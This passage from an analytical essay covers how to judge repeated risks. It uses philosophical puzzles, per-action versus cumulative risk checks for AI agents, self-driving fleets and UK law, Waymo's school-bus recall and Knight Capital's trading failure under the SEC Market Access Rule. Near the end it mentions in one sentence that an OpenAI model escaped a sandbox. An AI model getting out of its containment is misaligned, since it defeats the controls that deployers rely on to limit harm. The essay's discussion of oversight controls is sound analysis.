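- forbid some acts that are not certain to break it;
- treat morally equivalent acts alike, however one describes them;
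- permit only the less wrongful of two equally good acts when there is no third option.

A simple 5% threshold fails because it permits the two shots when they are described separately but forbids them when they are described as a pair. It also forbids both options to someone who must choose between a 6% risk and an 8% risk, although the 6% risk is plainly better. Tenenbaum's view that a series has moral features its parts lack would avoid the first problem, but Lee-Stronach warns that this view needs a justification beyond avoiding the puzzle.

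He finds two kinds of theory that meet all the conditions. One ranks avoiding wrong strictly above doing good, so the good an act does can only break ties. If saving the ten people counts only as a good, the shooter may not fire even once at a 4% risk of killing an innocent person, however many lives are at stake. The other kind caps how much good can count against a wrong. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, saving ten people as +45, and no amount of good as more than +50. One shot is permissible because its risk counts as −40 on average, against a benefit of +45. Adding a second shot brings the risk to −80 and the benefit to at most +50, so firing both is impermissible and the shooter should save one group and abandon the other.

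That is consistent, because the second shot is no longer permissible whether or not she fires the first. But the second group dies because she has already saved the first. Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong. This may explain why a rescue counts for less when it involves killing an innocent person, but it explains much less well why the second ten people count for less than the first ten.

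### The developer's choice

The following example applies these philosophers' arguments to AI developers, though none of them was writing about AI developers. Suppose a developer releases an agent that will face two situations, each calling for an action with a 4% chance of seriously harming someone. The agent's check allows any action whose chance of such harm is below 5%. At release, the developer makes one decision to let the agent act under this rule, rather than a separate decision about each action, and the chance of harm from that one decision is 7.8%.

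The developer is most like Tarsney's shooter who can only shoot both or neither. It controls the agent's tools, limits and number of users, but not each later action. The puzzle depends on two separate permissions that conflict with a prohibition on the pair. A developer that makes one release decision doesn't have those separate permissions, so the conflict doesn't arise. Even if every action passed its check, that does not show that the release was permissible. Tenenbaum's view leads to the same result, because releasing the agent is like taking the lift operator's job with the dog.

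Developers would fare better under Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reply. If an agent serves a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously harming each of them, each person's risk is far below 5%, but the agent will seriously harm about 100 people on average. The virus case is a good reason not to accept the low individual risk as a defence, even if the developer did not know which 100 people would be harmed.

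A release can be judged as a whole without applying the 5% limit to its total risk. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, the chance of at least one harm passes 5% after 513 actions, so the limit would rule out almost any widely used agent, just as it would rule out the courts. Huemer instead gives each possible wrong a large but finite weight and multiplies that weight by the wrong's probability. If killing an innocent person counts as heavily as 100 deaths, one shot at the skiers carries an expected harm equivalent to 4 deaths and saves ten people, while two shots carry the equivalent of 8 deaths and save twenty. Increasing the number of acts doesn't by itself change the balance. A developer could therefore defend a release that is almost certain to harm somebody if the benefits are large enough and the developer has not neglected inexpensive precautions.

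Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The risk from an agent may meet that condition for a user who benefits from it every day, but may not for a stranger whose data it leaks.

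The puzzle can return if a developer releases the agent in stages, for example by supplying one customer at a time and finding a 4% risk acceptable each time. It then makes separate choices, like the shooter with two bullets. Tenenbaum argues that someone who knows an act belongs to a planned series cannot choose to ignore the series, and this argument is more useful here than Tarsney's. A developer that already intends to supply a thousand customers should answer for the whole plan. One that reconsiders after each stage, and would stop if the evidence were bad, has a better claim to have each stage judged separately.

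The single-choice argument also doesn't help when the total risk comes from several companies. If ten developers each release an agent with an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 34%, although no developer chose that total. A regulator could cap the total risk, but would then face Huemer's problem with juries, since the last company to apply might have to meet a much stricter standard than the first.

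### The rule inside the agent

The agent still faces situations one at a time, so the developer has to design a rule for single actions. To keep the total risk of two actions within 5%, the developer can lower the limit on each to about 2.5%. That would block both of the 4% actions, however valuable they were. For 10,000 actions, the limit on each would have to be about 1 in 195,000, and a check might not be able to estimate such small risks reliably.

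The developer could instead give the agent a risk budget of 5% for the whole run. The agent could then take one action with a 4% risk, but would have only about 1% left for the other. Its options would depend on its earlier actions, so a minor task early in the run could use up the allowance needed for an important one later. Tarsney objects to a similar idea for people, since it seems wrong to forbid someone from taking a risk merely because she has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget" than somebody else.

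That objection is weaker for an agent working on one user's task, because nobody has a claim that its last action should meet the same standard as its first. It is stronger for an agent that serves many customers from one shared budget. The agent could refuse a customer's request in the afternoon after granting the same request to someone else that morning, and the customer would have much the same complaint as Huemer's defendant. The designer and the customer may reasonably want different rules, and the philosopher Johanna Thoma has examined this difference for artificial agents.

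## Self-driving cars: judging the manoeuvre and judging the fleet

When a self-driving car changes lanes, it makes a choice that a human driver used to make. The car cannot be morally responsible for that choice, so Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats it as a proxy that chooses on a human's behalf. It is often unclear whether the car stands in for its user, who would otherwise have been driving, or for someone who controls many cars at once, such as the designer or a regulator. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. She calls the two kinds of people low-level and high-level agents, but "user" and "designer" are clearer here because "agent" already means an AI system.

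The user needs to know what this car should do in this situation, while the designer needs to know what will happen if every car does the same thing whenever the situation arises. If the cars affect one another, users themselves have reason to want a common rule. Thoma cites an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that drivers who could adjust their cars' ethics might each pick a selfish setting, although all of them would prefer that everyone picked an altruistic one. Thoma argues that when outcomes are uncertain, the right choice depends on how often somebody makes it, even if the cars don't affect one another.

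### Caution in one choice and in a hundred

Designers usually build an artificial agent to maximise the expected value of some numerical measure of success, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent is risk neutral, because its choice depends only on that average. People are often risk averse. Someone may prefer a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average, perhaps because the first £100 is more useful to her than the next £200. That explanation does not apply when lives are at stake and each life counts equally.

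Thoma's main example is a rescue centre with one team and two accidents. At one accident, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral centre always sends the team to the uncertain rescue, which saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma believes that many people would choose the certain rescue even after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds that choice even harder to object to when the chance of saving three falls to 34%, although the uncertain rescue still saves slightly more people on average (1.02).

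Now suppose that a designer must settle 100 such choices at once, all independent and all decided in the same way. Always choosing certainty saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if the gamble succeeds 33 times or fewer. The chance that gambling does worse falls quickly as the choices multiply:

- with one choice, it is 50%;
- with 10 choices, it is about 17%;
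- with 100 choices, it is about 0.04%.

A designer who copies the user's caution is therefore almost certain to let more people die. Thoma concludes that someone who decides for many artificial agents should make them risk neutral in each choice.

She applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian while another car, with two people in it, comes up from behind in the next lane. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

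| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 2 |
| Expected deaths in one encounter | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 encounters | 300 | 200 |

Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. This is less convincing than the rescue example, because staying in lane is three times as likely to kill somebody, and only a driver unusually worried about a double fatality would prefer it. Her point about the designer doesn't depend on what drivers would choose. Over 100,000 independent encounters, the chance that changing lanes would kill more people than staying in lane is well below 0.1%.

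Repetition evens out luck only when the encounters are independent, so it does not correct an error in the probability estimates that every car shares. Suppose the software puts the chance of a fatal accident from changing lanes at 0.1% when it is really 0.2%. Changing lanes then kills about 400 people in 100,000 encounters, against 300 for staying in lane, and a larger fleet makes the worse result more certain. Even a risk-neutral designer should be cautious about estimates that thousands of cars share.

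### Can users and designers share the responsibility?

Many writers on AI ethics hold that designers and users share responsibility for what artificial agents do. Thoma doubts this, because the designers' and users' points of view can justify different designs. If designers follow users' cautious preferences, the fleet will almost certainly kill more people, and it seems unfair to hold designers responsible for deaths that result from other people's attitudes to risk. If they make the cars risk neutral, a car may save nobody when it could certainly have saved someone, a choice its user would never have endorsed. Anyone who has to answer for a car's choice can fairly ask that it be made from their point of view, but the same choice cannot satisfy both designers and users when their views conflict.

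Thoma does not say which point of view should win, and thinks the answer may vary from one use to another. In favour of users, she notes that reasonable people disagree about risk, and that a company or government that imposes one attitude on everybody takes over decisions that individuals used to make. Users are also closer to the harm, since they may witness it and have to live with the memory. In favour of designers, she notes that they settle thousands of choices at once. She also draws on an argument from luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Two people may use identical cars in identical ways, and only one of the cars may ever be in a situation where someone gets hurt, so it would be unfair to blame only that car's owner.

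On the road, the argument for users is weaker than Thoma allows. Respect for individual choice is a good reason to let people take risks with their own safety, but the stumbling pedestrian never agreed to the car owner's attitude to risk. Thoma's doubt about shared responsibility shows only that a designer and a user can't both be fully responsible for choosing the same rule. They could still be responsible for different things, the designer for the rule and the user for ignoring a warning or tampering with the car. Thoma also accepts that if a designer tried to build in the users' values but gave them no control, most of the responsibility would stay with the designer.

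### Five deaths a day

The designer's point of view turns very small risks into predictable numbers of deaths. Suppose that a manoeuvre, such as pulling out to pass a parked van, has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, and that a very large fleet performs it 50 million times a day. The expected number of deaths is

50,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 5 a day,

or about 1,800 a year. If the accidents are independent, only about one day in 150 will pass without a death.

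No robotaxi company yet operates on this scale. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, gives over 500,000 rides a week, according to a company representative quoted in the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). If each ride included ten such manoeuvres, the same risk would produce about one death a fortnight.

A limit on the chance of killing anyone at all would ban the large fleet, just as it would have closed Huemer's courts. A comparison with human drivers is more useful. If people performing the same 50 million manoeuvres on the same roads would cause ten deaths a day, and the fleet causes five, replacing them saves five lives a day. This is a strong argument for allowing the deployment, even though some particular victim would have lived under human drivers.

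The company can still be responsible for particular deaths when its fleet is safer than human drivers overall. If two of the five daily deaths came from a software fault that the company could repair in a week at little cost, leaving the fault in place would be indefensible, even though the fleet would still be twice as safe as human drivers. The average may also improve while risk shifts to other people, if the cars protect their passengers very well but hit more cyclists than human drivers do. And if cheap rides put many more cars on the road, total deaths can rise even as deaths per manoeuvre fall.

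Whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a car could beat that average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claims that the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The figure is the company's own and averages over everything the cars do. Peña gave it in the same statement that announced a recall because the cars had illegally passed school buses.

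A developer also can't easily establish such low risks before launch. By the same reasoning as for OpenAI's clean runs, the developer would need about 30 million manoeuvres without a death to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10 million. The large fleet would perform that many in about 14 hours. A regulator therefore has to approve the cars on incomplete evidence and keep checking them once they are on the road.

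### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for both kinds of judgement. Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a single vehicle or every vehicle of a given type. A vehicle must pass the self-driving test, which means it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister therefore judges how often vehicles will drive unsafely or break traffic law, and accepts that they sometimes will.

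The minister must also prepare a statement of safety principles, and cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement has taken effect. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The first aim sets a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers. Cars that meet this standard may still cause more deaths by adding to the traffic, a danger that only the second aim covers.

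Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company or possibly a person with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. The Act doesn't require it to be the car's manufacturer, so a software developer could take the role. When a car travels with nobody in charge inside it, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. The law thus separates the developer's duty to keep the car fit for approval from the deployer's duty to supervise its use.

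A single manoeuvre can still lead to sanctions. An authorised car commits a traffic infraction if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The test assumes that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so nobody has to ask what the car intended. After an infraction, the minister may fine the self-driving entity, order it to compensate other road users, or order it to make similar infractions less likely across all the cars it is responsible for. One infraction is also enough to justify changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation without the entity's consent. If the infraction was wholly the operator's fault, the entity faces none of these sanctions, except that its authorisation can still be suspended.

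A company can therefore be sanctioned for an infraction that was within the "acceptably low" risk its authorisation allowed. The authorisation limits how the company may use its cars but does not give it immunity for what they do. The minister has discretion and need not punish every infraction. An order to prevent similar infractions uses the single manoeuvre mainly as evidence about the rest of the fleet, which is sensible.

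The Act gives an immunity to the "user-in-charge", a person who is in the car and in a position to control it while it drives itself. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, but remains liable as a driver in other respects. The immunity ends if the car prompts the user to take over and the user has not done so within the time allowed. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or someone who deliberately interferes with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it is not authorised to. This is close to the division suggested above, in which users answer for their own conduct and not for what the software does.

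Under the Act, sanctions for infractions are civil, and criminal liability for bad driving does not pass from the user to the manufacturer. The Act's offences for self-driving entities and operators mainly concern information, and include giving the minister false or misleading facts about a vehicle's safety and withholding facts the law requires. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and someone is then killed or seriously injured in that kind of incident. A senior manager who consented to the offence can also be guilty. A company accused of giving false information or withholding it has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

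It is a separate offence to use a driverless car on the road, or to cause or permit another person to use one, unless the car has an authorised driverless feature switched on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The offence punishes the decision to put the car on the road, so the prosecution need not show that the car drove badly. A company may also be liable for general offences such as corporate manslaughter.

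Once vehicles are authorised, the minister must monitor their general performance, compare it with the safety principles and publish a report every year. The minister must also have arrangements to identify individual incidents, investigate their causes and decide whether to act against the company. The two duties complement each other, because a dangerous fault in one type of car might not show up in an annual average, and separate investigations could miss a slow rise in the accident rate.

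For prompt payment, victims rely instead on an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for the resulting death, injury or damage to other people's property. The victim need not prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, which may be the manufacturer. A bereaved family would be paid even if the fleet halved road deaths, because the claim does not depend on how the cars compare with human drivers.

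On 12 June 2026, most of the 2024 Act was not yet in force, and its provisions on authorisation, sanctions, immunity and monitoring had no start date. Two smaller changes, in force since 1 January, extended the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software. On 22 May the Department for Transport opened applications for a pilot scheme of driverless taxi and bus services while it worked on the wider regulations.

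The first robotaxi service in London did not use that scheme. The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London* reports that Uber and the British company Wayve obtained ordinary private hire licences in August. A supervisor on every ride keeps their hands off the wheel unless they need to intervene. Such a licence requires a human driver, and the driverless route was still unused in early September, as Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Under the Act, a car with a supervisor ready to intervene is not travelling autonomously.

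### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

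Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the road, which the feature had not caused before. Stopping for a school bus is correct, and so is getting out of the way of one that needs to move. The fault was in the prediction the car used to distinguish these situations. The collision-avoidance sensors and software continued to work, and no collision occurred.

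All 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the fault. Waymo widely deployed the release in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Someone judging that manoeuvre alone would see a minor violation that hurt nobody. But the release was much more serious than any single incident, because the same software was driving thousands of other cars past school buses.

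Media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, issued between 25 September and 14 November. On 2 December its safety board decided on a formal recall after considering, among other information, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

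All the cars had the fault because they shared the same software, but this also allowed Waymo to change every car in under two weeks. Any judgment of Waymo should therefore consider the correction as well as the fault. Waymo could plausibly argue that it had not foreseen how a better prediction method would interact with an old courtesy rule, although a test with a stationary school bus might have revealed the problem. As in the case of OpenAI's model, the company could no longer use that excuse once its engineers had found the cause. It then had to justify running the cars near schools until the correction was in place.

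The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district's letter of 20 November listed five incidents that month after software updates, and the district later told Reuters that Waymo had refused the request, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those incidents may have involved cars that had not yet received the full correction. Even so, such a limited pause would have been a modest precaution while Waymo checked whether the correction worked.

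Waymo said in January that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and it may be right. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) describes preliminary findings by federal accident investigators that five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January. But other drivers' bad behaviour was no reason to tolerate a known fault, and Waymo's own safety board did not treat it as one when it chose to recall the software.

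The January incident also shows why one correction may not be enough. The Waymo car stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The software error that Waymo had corrected in November may have played no part. The two failures looked the same to the children, but fixing the second would have to involve the assistants and the rule that lets a car rely on their answer.

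In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but not every incident leads to a citation. The first known incident, in September 2025, led to none, and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring.

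## Knight Capital: a law that makes each order answer for the total

Waymo had weeks to find and correct the fault in its cars. In automated share trading, a software fault can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, so American law requires brokers to check each order against a running total before it reaches an exchange. They must refuse any order that would take the total over a limit. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had no such firm-wide check. In about 45 minutes, it built up unwanted positions that cost it over $460 million.

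### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, settled its case against Knight Capital with an order. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to old software.

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide each customer's order, known as the parent order, into smaller child orders depending on how many shares were on offer, and to send these to exchanges. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

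On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. From 27 July its staff installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

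Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Knight's staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the other seven servers, and orders arriving there then started Power Peg as well.

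SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. The trades averaged about 100 shares and a loss of about $115, and nobody looking at just one of them would have worried about it.

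The trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors therefore got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Which checks existed

Knight could not have claimed that every order passed its safety checks. The 212 parent orders passed the checks for erroneous orders in the systems that handled orders before SMARS, and this was correct because they were genuine customer orders. The fault arose later, inside SMARS. Knight had no check that compared the child orders leaving SMARS with the parent orders that had entered it, so the child orders were neither rightly nor wrongly approved. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

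Knight's other controls failed for different reasons:

| Control | What it covered | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before SMARS | Parent orders | The parent orders were valid |
| Price cap | Orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market | It did not apply to the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Position limits for some trading groups | Positions those groups already held | They ignored orders that had not yet traded |
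| $2 million limit on one account | Positions from several sources, including trades that Knight could not match to a customer's order | Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order |
| Position monitor | Positions after each trade | It depended on a person to notice a problem, did not display the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy |

The unwanted positions were building up in the account with the $2 million limit, and senior staff noticed them when the market opened. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped SMARS almost at once.

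A better check on individual orders would also have helped. Many of the child orders were short sales, in which the seller does not own the shares and must borrow them for delivery. Knight marked these orders as ordinary sales and had not arranged to borrow the shares, so they were unlawful regardless of the total. A check on marking and borrowing would have caught them but let every purchase through.

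### The running total

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which already applied to Knight, required an automatic block. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gave an example of the danger. A faulty program repeatedly places orders for 300 shares at $20 a share, 1,000 times a second. Each order is worth only $6,000, but if nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total.

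The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. They must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for their own trading. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would push the total over the relevant threshold before it reaches the market. The controls must also catch orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or their apparent duplication of earlier orders.

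The check on the total works like a ledger. Let L be the limit, E the value of the orders entered so far, and v the value of the next order. The broker accepts the order only if

E + v ≤ L

and then adds v to E. Suppose the limit is $10 million and a program sends a series of orders to buy $50,000 of shares:

| Order | Value | Total if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $50,000 | $50,000 | Accepted |
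| 2nd | $50,000 | $100,000 | Accepted |
| 100th | $50,000 | $5,000,000 | Accepted |
| 200th | $50,000 | $10,000,000 | Accepted |
| 201st | $50,000 | $10,050,000 | Refused |

Even if the 201st order is identical to the first, the ledger blocks it because of the 200 before it. A check that examined only the order itself would have to treat the two alike. The broker doesn't need to know whether the program is faulty or which order was a mistake.

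The total includes orders that have not yet traded. One firm that commented on the draft rule wanted to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because exposure can build up too quickly. It allowed brokers to discount orders that are unlikely to trade. If a broker's records show that one in four of its orders leads to a trade, it might enter each $50,000 order as $12,500, and the ledger would accept 800 orders. If a fault caused all of them to trade, the broker would hold $40 million of shares, four times its limit. Brokers are supposed to keep testing their discounts, but a discount based on normal trading is least reliable during a malfunction.

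A broker connected to several exchanges can divide the limit among them. With five exchanges, each might get $2 million, and the broker would refuse the 41st order of $50,000 for any one exchange even if the other four had received none. This wastes some of the limit but avoids having to keep a single ledger that is always up to date. A company running many copies of an AI agent could make the same trade-off.

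SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that sending an excessive order and immediately trying to cancel it does not satisfy the rule, because the order might trade first. After the ledger has blocked an order, the broker may raise the limit if that is appropriate in the circumstances, but it must record its reasons. Trading can therefore continue that day, but only after someone has decided to allow it.

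That possibility and the separate limits for each customer partly answer Huemer's objection to capping a total. The last defendant in his example faced a stricter standard because of other people's trials. A customer whose 201st order is refused has usually reached the limit through their own earlier orders, and can ask the broker to raise it.

Brokers can use their business judgement to set the limit, but they must be able to show why they chose that figure and how it meaningfully limits exposure. A limit of $10 billion would have let through everything that Knight accumulated. FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, lists failings found in its inspections in its guidance *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set unreasonable limits, some rely on several separate systems without considering them together, and some lack proper procedures for changing limits during the day. Those procedures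 matter because a running total offers no protection if staff can raise the limit whenever it gets in their way.

### Where the SEC found fault

Apart from the short sales, the SEC based its case on how Knight had designed, tested and supervised its controls. It said Knight had been breaking the Market Access Rule since at least 14 July 2011, more than a year before the failure. Knight was therefore in breach even on days when SMARS worked properly, and the breach did not depend on a fault in any particular order.

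The design was deficient because Knight's capital limits could not block orders and Knight had no adequate check at the exit from SMARS. The testing was deficient because Knight had not retested Power Peg after moving the counter. Supervision was deficient partly because no second technician reviewed the deployment, a check that could have caught the missed server. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once the trouble began, the technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

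Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. But it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing each of its filters thoroughly but never asking what its agent could do if one failed.

The rule already required brokers to link their limits to an automatic block, so the SEC's case is stronger than the hindsight criticism that a second technician should have checked the servers. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

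The SEC found that Knight had acted "willfully", which in securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The requirement that controls be "reasonably designed" resembles the reasonable care standard in negligence law, except that the SEC can enforce it without an injured party. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. It paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

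The penalty went to the US Treasury, not to investors who had received worse prices, and was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Knight had a strong financial reason to install a working limit but had not done so. A company whose AI agent mainly endangers other people has less incentive to install one, which is an argument for requiring such limits by law.

### AI agents that trade

The Market Access Rule covers orders generated by a computer as well as those entered by a person, so a broker that sends an AI agent's orders to an exchange has to apply it. Several American brokers began offering such agents to ordinary investors in 2026. One of them, Robinhood, began letting customers connect agents such as Claude to a separate trading account in May. Customers must put money into this account before the agent can use it, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading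 and credit card*, so the agent cannot spend the rest of their savings.

This caps the customer's exposure without anyone having to judge individual trades. But the Market Access Rule mainly protects brokers and markets from excessive or mistaken orders. It does little to protect the money in the account, and an agent could lose a customer's whole deposit through a series of bad investments that never exceeded a limit. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood holds users responsible for all trades, including those an agent makes without asking. Robinhood also warns that agents' strategies can be hard to stop in real time.

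A cap on the total also has to be well below what the owner cannot afford to lose. In February 2026 a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent everything it held, according to Finder's *What happens to your money*. The bot reported a loss of about $250,000. A total limit equal to the bot's balance would have allowed that payment, but a cap on each transaction would probably have blocked it, so a running total does not replace checks on single actions. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, lets users set both kinds of limit for their agents.

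Some dangers can't be detected by checking each customer's account separately. If 100,000 customers each give an agent $10,000 and all the agents buy the same share at once, they spend $1 billion together, although every account is within its limit. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* explains that Democratic members of the US House of Representatives raised this kind of herding in a letter to the SEC in June, because they worry that agents trained on similar data may independently make the same trades. The letter also raises the accountability of AI developers, according to *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* (Jarvis, 2026).

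### Harms without a price

Most harms from AI agents are harder to add up than share orders, which can be totaled in dollars. A hospital agent might discharge some patients too early, reveal one patient's records and delete a week of appointments. There is no agreed way to combine these three harms into one number. Someone would have to decide beforehand how many lost appointments are as bad as one leaked record, and patients might reasonably reject the answer.

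This objection is weaker than it looks, because the Market Access Rule adds up exposure, which is only a rough guide to loss, rather than harm itself. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and with luck it might have made a profit. A company can likewise count things related to harm, such as records opened, files deleted or messages sent to outsiders. For the clinic's purchasing agent that emptied a shared depot, the number of doses would have been an excellent measure.

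However, exposure in dollars is a fairly reliable guide to the possible loss. A buyer of $50,000 of shares can lose at most $50,000, though a short seller can lose more. The number of emails sent is not a reliable guide to harm, because one email containing a patient's diagnosis can do more damage than 10,000 routine reminders. A limit on emails could therefore stop useful work long before it prevented a serious leak.

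A broker also knows an order's value when it sends the order, whereas a hospital may discover an unsafe discharge only when the patient returns, and may never discover a leak. If a company waits for reports of harm, its total will be out of date, as Knight's position monitor was when trading was heavy. The company could avoid the delay by counting actions when the agent takes them, just as brokers count orders before they are executed, but only if it already knows which actions are dangerous.

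The developer may also never observe the harm. If it supplies an agent to many businesses, it may have records of the agent's actions but not of their effects on the businesses' customers. Each business might know only about its own customers. Brokers have a similar problem on a smaller scale. SEC staff say that a broker should consider a customer's activity in all markets when it sets the customer's limit, but that the broker need only deduct orders for securities that go to exchanges and similar systems, so futures and swaps do not reduce the remaining allowance.

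The rule works as well as it does partly because every order it covers must go through a broker, which must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks. An AI agent may be able to act through email, a web browser, a company database and computer commands, each with its own checks. The nearest equivalent of the broker is a sandbox in which the deployer controls every exit, but OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of one.

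These differences affect what one can fairly expect of a company. If its agent spends money, orders medicine or deletes files, a running total is easy to keep, and the company would have little excuse for leaving one out. If the likely harm is a leaked secret or a bad medical decision, the company may have no reliable number to limit. It can still take precautions that don't require measuring harm, such as testing old code before reusing it, making sure that someone reads the warnings, and deciding in advance who may disconnect the agent. Some researchers propose using the estimated probability of harm as the common unit. A running total could then cover many more kinds of action, but it would be only as reliable as the estimates.

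## Two proposals for counting total risk in each check

With the chance of harm as the common unit, a developer could add up the risks an agent takes in much the same way as a broker adds up the money at risk in its orders. If the actions in a run have residual risks h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_T, then

chance of at least one harm ≤ h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T

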